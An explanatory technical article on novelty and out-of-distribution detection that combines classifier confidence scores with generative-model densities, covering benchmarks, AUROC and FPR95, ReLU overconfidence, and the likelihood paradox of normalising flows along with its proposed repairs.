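# Hybrid novelty detectors that combine classifier confidence with generative-model scores

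## Novelty detection and its two kinds of signal

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in some respect from the data a model learned from. It matters most where abnormal examples are scarce. The operator of a critical machine, for example, may have many sensor records of normal operation but very few of failures. *A review of novelty detection* notes that there are too few of these to build an explicit model of each abnormal class. The usual approach is therefore to model the normal data and flag inputs that differ from it.

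Suppose a user gives a photograph of an aeroplane to an image classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The right answer is "neither", but the classifier can only choose "cat" or "dog". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and add that the classifier may even choose with high confidence if the aeroplane shares whatever features separate cats from dogs. A novelty detector runs alongside the classifier to flag images that belong to neither class.

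One kind of signal comes from the classifier. In the layer just before the output, a neural classifier represents an image as a vector of numbers, called its features. The output layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by their sum. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an image of an aeroplane a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The largest probability, here 0.95, is the classifier confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low value suggests that the image is novel, but a high value is weaker evidence that it is familiar, because the classifier must divide all the probability between cats and dogs even when the image shows neither.

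A generative model provides a different signal because it models the inputs, not their labels. After training on the same photographs, it gives each image x a probability density p(x), which should be high for images like those in the training set and low elsewhere. This does not always hold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on images of everyday objects gave a higher density to images of house numbers. The usual generative score is −log p(x), so an improbable input scores high. The same kind of model can also be trained on the classifier's features instead of raw pixels, which yields a feature density.

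A hybrid detector uses both signals, in its score or in its training. Its designers hope that the two signals fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues observe the same hope behind detectors that combine features with logits.

### What counts as novel

In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data. A novel input comes from another source or belongs to a class absent from training; papers also call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), open-set or unknown. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one. A source is out-of-distribution if, for any share of its probability, however large, some region contains that share while in-distribution data have practically no probability there. Their example is a car compared with a collection of animals. The definition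 concerns pairs of input and label, but a detector sees only the input. A photograph labelled "wolf" has zero probability in a data set of labelled cats and dogs, but the photograph itself may look much like a husky.

Data can differ from the training set through semantic shift, which introduces new classes, or covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but leaves their labels valid. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a classifier of cats and dogs, for which a fox is a semantic shift and a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift. Covariate shift changes p(x) but keeps p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, whereas semantic shift changes p(y|x). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so a fox photographed at night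 can show a large shift on both.

Zhang and colleagues think a detector should not flag the dog in the raincoat. They count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, since a blurry dog is still a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives a reason to flag such images anyway, since a system deployed at night may perform worse even if it meets only familiar categories. Whether to flag them depends on what the operator will do with the warning. That decision also affects the choice of signal, because a generative model fitted to raw pixels without labels has no basis for separating a harmless change of lighting from a new class.

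Novel inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. For the cat and dog classifier, a fox is near novelty and an aeroplane is far novelty.

### Neighbouring tasks

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as a task in which a model trains on K of N classes, meets all N at test time, and has to label the K known classes correctly while rejecting the rest. It treats novelty detection in the narrow sense as the extreme case K = 1, where all the training data form one normal class and the model doesn't have to tell known classes apart. A system can therefore detect novelty well and still do badly at open-set recognition because it confuses known classes, such as cats and dogs.

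Researchers use these terms loosely, however. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes five such tasks by several criteria, including the kind of shift and whether the system must also classify the known inputs. Its successor, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), acknowledges that open-set recognition and OOD detection differed mainly in how their benchmarks were set up. The documentation of PyTorch-OOD, a software library for the field, also says there is no clear consensus on the names.

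Selective classification, unlike novelty detection, aims to avoid mistakes whatever their cause. *Into the Unknown* (2020) describes it as rejecting inputs based on a confidence score. If a photograph is so blurred that it might show a cat or a dog, a selective classifier should decline to label it, but a pure novelty detector should accept it because it comes from the right source. Both should reject the aeroplane. Many deployed systems need to reject both the blurred photograph and the aeroplane, which is one practical reason to combine confidence with density.

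### AUROC and FPR95

A novelty detector gives each input a score, higher for more novel inputs, and flags every input whose score reaches a threshold. Some papers use the opposite sign, such as Li and colleagues, whose MSP score is high for in-distribution inputs. Reversing the sign of such a score gives the same ranking as the convention used here.

Ten invented scores for the cat and dog classifier show how researchers measure the quality of such a ranking.

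| Input | Source | Novelty score | In-distribution scores below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | in-distribution | 0.05 | |
| Sharp dog | in-distribution | 0.10 | |
| Half-hidden cat | in-distribution | 0.15 | |
| Dog from behind | in-distribution | 0.20 | |
| Fox | novel | 0.25 | 4 |
| Dark-furred dog | in-distribution | 0.30 | |
| Wolf | novel | 0.50 | 5 |
| Blurred cat | in-distribution | 0.60 | |
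| Aeroplane | novel | 0.80 | 6 |
| Page of text | novel | 0.90 | 6 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Four novel and six in-distribution inputs make 24 pairs. The four novel inputs score higher than 4, 5, 6 and 6 of the in-distribution inputs, for a total of 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

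FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Accepting five of the six in-distribution inputs would reach only 83%, so the threshold has to rise above 0.60 for the detector to accept all six, including the blurred cat. The detector then also accepts the fox and the wolf, two of the four novel inputs, so the FPR95 is 50%.

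The same change in scores can affect the two measures very differently. If the blurred cat had scored 0.35, AUROC would have risen only from 0.875 to 0.917, while FPR95 would have halved to 25%. A few difficult in-distribution inputs can dominate FPR95, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs. Neither measure depends on how common novel inputs are, so an operator cannot work out from them alone what proportion of alarms will be false.

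Papers also disagree about which class FPR95 treats as positive. Li and colleagues use the definition just given, but Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones. In the table, catching all four novel inputs requires setting the threshold at the fox's score of 0.25, which also flags the dark-furred dog and the blurred cat, or two of the six in-distribution inputs (33%). The same ten scores give an FPR95 of 50% or 33%, depending on the paper, but the AUROC is the same under both definitions.

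### The benchmark pairs

Researchers test detectors by pairing an in-distribution collection of images with a collection from elsewhere. Four pairs recur in the literature.

- CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 sets small photographs in ten classes, such as bird and truck, against a hundred other classes from the same parent collection, so that the classes change and the style of image hardly does.
- CIFAR-10 against SVHN sets the same ten classes against photographs of house numbers, a case of far novelty.
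- ImageNet against Textures sets about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes against images of surface patterns.
- ImageNet against iNaturalist replaces the patterns with photographs of plants and animals in nature.

Zhang and colleagues place both ImageNet pairs in their far group. For CIFAR-10, they judged nearness by what the images show. ImageNet's thousand varied classes make that judgement hard, so for ImageNet they looked at how well detectors did on each data set and grouped the harder ones as near. MSP averages an AUROC of 0.76 on the near group and 0.85 on the far group, a gap partly due to grouping the data sets by difficulty.

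### From a density check to the first hybrids

The idea of guarding a neural network with a density model predates deep learning. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) addressed the industrial concern that a network that performs well in testing may give unreliable outputs in routine use, because it meets inputs that differ from its training data. Bishop studied how an input's novelty relates to the output's reliability and tried the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) summarises the decision rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood, log p(x). Nalisnick and colleagues explain that where the density is low, the classifier has probably seen too few examples to make a reliable decision, so the system should refuse to predict.

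Later authors credit Bishop with the proposal, though others were working on similar ideas. Smyth and Mellstrom, in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, had already used density estimates to reject unfamiliar classes in a NASA fault-diagnosis task. At about the time of Bishop's paper, Smyth combined a density model with a neural classifier in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* and called the result "hybrid".

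Smyth's construction adds an "unknown" class to the known ones. The density model supplies p(x | known), the designer supplies a density for unknown inputs and a guess at how often they occur, and Bayes' rule gives

P(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) P(unknown) / (p(x | unknown) P(unknown) + p(x | known) P(known)).

The detector then divides the remaining probability among the known classes in proportion to the classifier's probabilities. Suppose that one input in ten is unknown and that the aeroplane photograph is one hundredth as probable under the model of cats and dogs as under the density for unknown inputs. Then P(unknown | x), the probability that the photograph shows neither animal, is 10/(10 + 0.9), or about 0.92, and the classifier's 0.95 for "cat" falls to 0.95 × 0.08, or about 0.08. The weak point is the density for unknown inputs. Smyth used a flat one over a bounded range and admitted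 that the choice is basically ill-posed.

Smyth tested the method on the pointing system of a 34-metre spacecraft-tracking antenna in California, using a classifier that distinguished normal operation from three known faults. During one two-minute stretch the hybrid flagged an unknown state, and Smyth later found large transients of unknown origin in the sensor data. The classifier alone also detected an abnormality but labelled it as one of the known faults. Smyth reported, without giving figures, that the density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the hybrid but was much worse at telling the known states apart.

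### Where the two signals can meet

Smyth trained the two models separately, then combined their outputs. Modern detectors that combine signals in the final score often do so more crudely. Hybrid-Add, a baseline that Li and colleagues built, rescales MSP and the Mahalanobis distance and adds them together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features. Anyone with a trained classifier can add such a score without retraining the classifier.

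The signals can also meet in joint training. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, put a linear classifier on top of a normalising flow, an invertible network that gives an exact density by mapping data to a simple distribution. Training maximises

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

summed over the training set. The weight λ keeps the density term in proportion, since an image has vastly more dimensions than a label. The classifier and the density share the flow's parameters, so each influences what the other learns, and one pass through the network yields both values.

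A single model can also yield both signals by construction. A generative classifier learns a separate density p(x|k) for each class k. Weighting these densities by class frequency and summing them gives p(x), and dividing one class's weighted density by p(x) gives the probability of that class given x. Smyth knew of such classifiers but avoided relying on one because they tend to use data less efficiently and cope badly with many input dimensions. This approach is close to joint training, since at λ = 1 the flow's objective is exactly the log of the joint density p(x, y).

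A detector can be trained as a hybrid but use only one signal at test time. For example, the flow of Nalisnick and colleagues rejects an input when p(x) falls below a threshold set slightly under the lowest density in the training set, and does not use the class probabilities. The labels still affect the score, because they helped shape the parameters from which the model computes p(x). Comparing this density with that of a flow trained without labels would show whether the labels helped. Comparing the density score with one that also includes the class probabilities, using the same trained model, would show whether confidence adds anything at test time.

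## What classifier confidence measures

The classifier half of a hybrid detector uses the logits f_1, …, f_K of the K known classes and their softmax probabilities p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j). Most detectors compute one of four scores from these values. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gains a third class, "rabbit", and gives a photograph logits of 4, 1 and 0. The table shows the four scores for this photograph and for another whose logits are each 3 lower.

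| Score (higher = more novel) | Formula | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 1, −2, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_k | −0.936 | −0.936 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Maximum logit | −max f_k | −4 | −1 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_k) | −4.07 | −1.07 |

Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads probability over the classes. It ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K (here 1.10), when all K classes are equally probable.

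### What softmax discards

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential in softmax by exp(c). This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The two photographs in the table therefore have the same MSP and entropy, but the second is more novel by maximum logit and energy.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, express this loss of information as an identity in which the log of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the first photograph, −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, which is the log of 0.936. Adding the same constant to every logit raises one term by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the MSP stays the same. They compare a CIFAR-10 image with a house number from SVHN. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave the two images confidences of 1.0 and 0.99,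 but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a much wider gap.

The level of the logits, which softmax discards, is useful only if it differs between known and novel inputs. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) notes that novel inputs tend to produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude and that softmax normalises out much of this information. It reports better detection with the maximum logit. Softmax keeps some of the information, because scaling up the features multiplies the logits and widens the differences between them. Doubling the first photograph's logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises the MSP from 0.936 to 0.997. The magnitude does not always fall for novel inputs. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes PostMax, a detector that divides the logits by the feature magnitude because its designers found larger magnitudes for unknown inputs on large-scale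 data.

Maximum logit has another advantage when many classes look alike. If a classifier of dog breeds gives a photograph logits of 8 for "husky", 8 for "malamute" and 0 for "poodle", its confidence is only 0.5, but its largest logit is as high as it would be for an unmistakable husky. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the score for this reason. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, it barely changed the average AUROC (0.902 against 0.901 for MSP). On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 0.760 to 0.858. Much of that gain came from detecting computer-generated blobs. When the novel images were real scenes of other kinds, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

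### Which label fits, and whether any label fits

Low confidence means that the classifier's evidence does not settle which known label fits an input. Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty and distinguish it from OOD uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether any known label fits. They argue that logit-based scores measure label uncertainty, while people who use them for novelty detection want to measure OOD uncertainty.

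The chance that a photograph shows a cat is the chance that it shows any known animal, multiplied by the chance that it shows a cat given that it shows a known animal. A classifier trained only on known animals estimates only the second factor. Suppose one photograph has a 49% chance of being a cat, a 49% chance of being a dog and a 2% chance of being something else, while for another the chances are 1%, 1% and 98%. A perfect cat-and-dog classifier gives both a confidence of 0.5. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, use a case like this, where all known classes are equally probable, to show that a decision based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be entirely independent of how probable the unknown class is. They add that maximum logit can also fail, because it too contains no information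 about the novel inputs.

If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, both known classes, either label is correct and the classifier may divide its probability equally between them. A detector based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) then wrongly flags the photograph as novel.

The opposite error occurs when a novel image, like the aeroplane mentioned earlier, shares the trait that separates the known classes. A classifier that tells dogs from cats by snout length will label a long-snouted anteater "dog" with high confidence, because its training didn't require it to represent the rest of the animal. Li and colleagues produced this error by training a small network to separate the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then giving it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with confidences distributed almost exactly as they were for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have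 separated the two.

### Tests on ImageNet and on language

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes but carry only one label. Li and colleagues identified such photographs from human annotations and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) built the dataset to test semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. They drew its 31,807 images from ImageNet's parent collection, so the images resemble ImageNet's in style. They also spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can distinguish from ImageNet's own, excluding look-alikes such as violas and violins.

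MSP separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an average AUROC of 0.80 across the 13 networks that Yang and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues, using other networks, found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when the ImageNet photographs were ones with several labels. These photographs are no more novel than the rest of ImageNet, so the lower AUROC reflects label uncertainty.

Li and colleagues also found that a standard ImageNet classifier was often highly confident on novel images from the "Striped" class of Textures, where all the logit-based scores performed about as well as guessing. One plausible reason is that stripes help to identify ImageNet's zebras, so a striped pattern would play the same role as the anteater's snout.

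MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 models and three novel collections (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). Maximum logit, entropy and energy also averaged above 60%. Guessing would give 95%, so the scores carry information, but most novel images are still accepted as known. Li and colleagues attribute this to the low label uncertainty of the novel images. Ambiguous known images must also contribute, because keeping 95% of ImageNet requires a threshold lenient enough to accept many photographs that show several objects. Bigger models with more pretraining do better. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of MSP fell from 83% for a small network, ResNet-18, to 56% for the largest model tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

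Their language test used BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI. Each item in that data set is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART labelled 96.3% of the Multi-NLI test items correctly. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, the four scores had an FPR95 of 95% to 96%, no better than guessing. On QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, the FPR95 is 83% to 88% in the published table but above 92% in the accompanying text.

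The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. The change is therefore a covariate shift, and a confident answer may well be correct. Whether a detector should flag such items is the same question as whether it should flag the dog in the raincoat. QNLI is a better test of novelty because it has a different task, which is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

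### Confidence far from the training data

A common family of neural network classifiers can become more confident on inputs very far from anything in the training set. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Take a network whose only input is snout length x, in arbitrary units. The training cats have values near 1 and the training dogs near 3. Suppose the network has learned the logits

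f_cat = 2 max(0, 2 − x) and f_dog = 2 max(0, x − 2).

At x = 2, halfway between the two groups, the confidence is 0.5. For a typical dog at x = 3, it is 0.88. At x = 10, far beyond every training example, the dog logit is 16, the cat logit is 0 and the confidence exceeds 0.999999. All four scores rank this input as less novel than a typical dog. The energy, for example, falls from −2.1 at x = 3 to −16 at x = 10.

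*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers in general become almost certain of one class when an input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by a growing factor α eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the logit for class k is α s_k + a_k, with s_k and a_k fixed. The logit with the largest slope s_k then exceeds the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α, so the softmax confidence for that class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in a region.

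Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common way to soften overconfident classifiers, only increases the distance from the training data at which their confidence becomes high. Hein and colleagues also showed that not every kind of classifier becomes highly confident far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds according to how close the input is to a training example, so when the input is far from all of them, the responses approach zero and the classes become almost equally probable.

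Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested the construction by scaling up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For their CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which takes the pixels well outside that range. When they forced the pixels back into range, each of the four networks with ordinary training was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

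### Why confidence works at all

Confidence detects novel inputs better than these failures suggest. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that one-dimensional pictures like the snout example are misleading because they leave the network nothing to filter. A deep network learns to extract the features that separate its classes and suppress everything else. Most novel images lack those features or have them in unfamiliar combinations, so the network's response is weaker or points in an unusual direction.

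They summarise the effect in a simplified formula for K evenly spaced classes:

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r (cos θ + 1/(K − 1)))).

Here r is the length of the feature vector and represents how strongly the distinguishing features are present, and θ is the vector's angle from the closest class direction. With ten classes, r = 10 and cos θ = 0.9 give a confidence of 0.9996. A weaker, less familiar response, with r = 5 and cos θ = 0.5, gives 0.70.

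To find out why confidence fails, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five collections of small images and tested each network against the other four collections. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, while a density model fitted to the same networks' features reached 0.926. They attribute this 4.2-point gap to the combined effect of overconfidence on unfamiliar features and ambiguity among the known classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to novel and known inputs that share the same features. If so, this overlap lowered AUROC more than the runaway confidence of the ReLU example did, and a hybrid that reads only those features could not correct for it. The split assumes that the density model was accurate. It probably also understates the effect of ambiguity on data such as ImageNet, because Pearce and colleagues chose collections with few ambiguous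 images.

### What confidence contributes

The filtering that Pearce and colleagues describe makes confidence somewhat less sensitive to irrelevant detail. For example, when Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ostrich in an ImageNet photograph, the classifier's confidence fell from about 100% to 98%, which was still higher than its confidence for 95.3% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. By energy, the zoomed ostrich ranked as more familiar than 83.7% of those images, down from over 99% before the zoom.

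A broader comparison by Yang and colleagues supports this. It tested whether detectors rated photographs of new classes as more novel than sketches of known ones. MSP had an AUROC of 0.46, energy 0.40 and the Mahalanobis distance, which uses features, 0.31. All three are worse than guessing, so even MSP tended to rate an unusual style as more novel than a new class.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the small weights a classifier learns help it tell known classes apart but also suppress information that could reveal an unknown one. Their detector combines the features from before and after this suppression, and removing either set made it perform worse.

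MSP requires little extra computation because the classifier already computes the logits. It also has no settings to tune and needs no examples of novel inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced MSP as a baseline and warned against taking its value literally. The paper's handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because most digits received even higher confidence.

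They also showed that MSP finds likely mistakes on known classes, separating correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. This makes a flagged input harder to interpret, because it may be either novel or a misclassified example of a known class. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that low-confidence mistakes fall in the same range of MSP and energy scores as novel inputs, and that mislabelled training data can leave this overlap in place even when the classifier looks accurate on clean test data.

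Whether the overlap matters depends on the detector's purpose. Yang and colleagues compared nine scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. Maximum logit beat MSP by 0.7 points of AUROC at finding new classes. MSP was the best of the nine at catching wrong labels of any kind, whether the image was novel or merely difficult, with 0.869 against 0.841 for maximum logit and 0.659 for the Mahalanobis distance. MSP and maximum logit ranked the novel images almost identically. Maximum logit did better on new classes only because it rated misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, which helps an operator collect new classes but lets more wrong labels through.

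## What a generative model's score measures

A density model assigns a number p(x), which many papers call the likelihood, to every possible input x. These numbers must integrate to 1 over the input space, so raising the density in one place means lowering it elsewhere. Training raises the average of log p(x) over the training data, so one might expect p(x) to be low for inputs unlike that data.

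A density gives a probability only when it is integrated over a range. If x is a snout length in centimetres, p(x) is a probability per centimetre. Its value depends on the units, so the same animal has a tenth of the density when its snout is measured in millimetres.

### How a normalising flow computes a density

A normalising flow uses an invertible function f to turn each input x into a point z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. Training shapes f so that the training data, after this transformation, roughly follow a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the input:

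p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first factor is the density of z under the simple distribution. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f stretches a short interval around x to twice its length, the shorter interval holds all the probability that p_Z spreads over the longer one, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

In a one-dimensional example, let x be an animal's snout length divided by the typical length, and suppose the flow has learned f(x) = ln x. The stretch is the derivative, f'(x) = 1/x.

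| Snout length x | z = ln x | p_Z(z) | Stretch 1/x | p(x) | Novelty score −ln p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.314 | 2 | 0.627 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.314 | 0.5 | 0.157 | 1.85 |

A snout half the typical length and one twice the typical length are equally far from the centre in z, but the shorter one has four times the density because the mapping from z to length stretches short lengths less than long ones.

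For images, f is a deep network, and the stretch is the determinant of a matrix with thousands of rows. Many flows use coupling layers to make this determinant quick to compute. A coupling layer leaves one half of the pixel values, x_a, unchanged and transforms the other half, x_b, into (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)), where a neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s. The log of the stretch is then the sum of the values of s.

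Other generative models provide scores that can stand in for an exact density. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A detector can use the reconstruction error as a novelty score, on the assumption that the network reconstructs only familiar images well. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a probabilistic model of the code, which gives a lower bound on log p(x). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its average error over many noise levels, called the diffusion loss, approximates a similar bound.

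### House numbers under a model of everyday objects

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers, on CIFAR-10 to test whether novel inputs get low densities. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log₂ density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average.

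The whole SVHN distribution had shifted towards higher density, so a few odd images did not cause the reversal. The reversal was present throughout training and remained after averaging five separately trained flows. It also appeared in a VAE and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. It occurs in only one direction, since a flow trained on SVHN does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10. The most probable images were blank ones of a single colour, at 0.589 bits.

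### Why simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, because it raised SVHN's density above CIFAR-10's. But SVHN still scored higher when they trained a flow whose volume term is the same for every input. Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10: its pixel values have about the same mean but a smaller variance. Shrinking the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density of both datasets.

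Even in one dimension, a generative model can score novel data as more familiar than its training data. Suppose the training data follow a standard normal distribution and the model fits them perfectly. Data with mean 0 and variance v then have an average log density of −0.919 − v/2 under the model. The training data, with v = 1, average −1.419. Novel data with v = 0.25 average −1.044, which is higher because they lie closer to the peak.

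Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity that covers the general case. The average log density of in-distribution data minus that of novel data equals

D(novel ‖ p) − D(in ‖ p) + H(novel) − H(in).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model p fits a source. H is the entropy of the source, a measure of how varied its inputs are (not the entropy of a classifier's probabilities). In the example, the terms are 0.318 − 0 − 0.693 = −0.375, which matches the difference between −1.419 and −1.044. A perfect model makes the second term zero, but the entropies don't depend on the model. If the novel source is much less varied than the training source, its inputs can have higher densities on average than the training inputs, however good the model is.

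Kim and Yoon added random noise to the SVHN images. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 1% of the pixel range, the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1. The noisy images still show house numbers, so the improvement came from their texture rather than their content.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the sensitivity to texture to the coupling layers. Large values of s raise the density through the stretch, but they also push z away from the centre to where p_Z is low, unless the shift t first cancels most of x_b. The network therefore learns to predict one half of the pixels from the other. In the usual checkerboard split, each missing pixel has visible neighbours, which tend to be similar in colour. A flow trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, easily predicted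 the missing pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same values on the training set and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of novel inputs. Maximum likelihood training favors neither, so the flow's architecture determines which one it learns. When the researchers narrowed the network that computes s and t so that it could no longer copy local detail, a flow trained on clothing gave digits lower densities than clothing. After the same change, a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, still gave SVHN slightly higher densities than CelebA.

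In high dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost none of the probability, so an input can have high density and still be atypical. Suppose z has 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates. The density is highest at the origin, but a random draw almost always lies at a distance close to √3072, or about 55, because its squared coordinates sum to about 3,072. A typical draw has a log density about 1,536 below the peak. A blank image is like the origin, since its density is very high but a model of photographs would almost never generate one.

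### Repairs

Three families of repair follow from these explanations.

- A likelihood ratio uses the score log p_b(x) − log p(x), where p_b is a second model meant to capture background and other generic statistics. Kirichenko and colleagues trace this version to Jie Ren and colleagues, who blamed the reversal on backgrounds.
- A complexity correction subtracts the size of the compressed image file, in bits, from −log₂ p(x). A simple image compresses well and so gets a smaller deduction. As file size behaves like a negative log density under a generic image model, the correction is itself a kind of likelihood ratio.
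- A typicality test flags inputs whose log density is unusually high as well as unusually low. It cannot detect novel data whose log densities are distributed like those of the training data.

Kim and Yoon compared these repairs on one kind of flow, ResFlow, over ten pairs of data sets. The table shows the AUROC for four of the pairs, each with the in-distribution data set listed first, and the average over all ten. One typicality test uses the distance of z from the origin, and the other uses the log density.

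| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 | 0.61 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 | 0.77 |
| Typicality of z | 0.934 | 0.378 | 0.597 | 0.006 | 0.70 |
| Typicality of log density | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 | 0.84 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 | 0.69 |
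| Feature similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99 |

Every repair greatly improves detection when the training data is CIFAR-10 and the novel data is SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, but each does worse than the plain density on some other pair. For example, when the training data is digits and the novel data is clothing, the plain density works well, but the likelihood ratio and one of the typicality tests rank nearly all the clothing as less novel than the digits. An operator therefore can't tell which repair to use without knowing whether novel inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data.

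The method in the last row scores an image without the flow, by its similarity to the nearest training image, measured on the features of a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon use this similarity to decide how much noise to add to an image before the flow scores it, so that unfamiliar images get more noise and therefore lower densities. Their method reaches 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it does just as well when the flow receives only the noise. They do not claim that it beats the similarity alone.

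Another experiment used an artificially poor similarity signal, with an AUROC of about 0.76, on three pairs with SVHN as the training data. Adding the flow raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. The flow's plain density had scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so the combination was far worse than the density alone.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the usual fixes all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as weaker detectors than dedicated discriminative ones, and attributes this to the same reversal.

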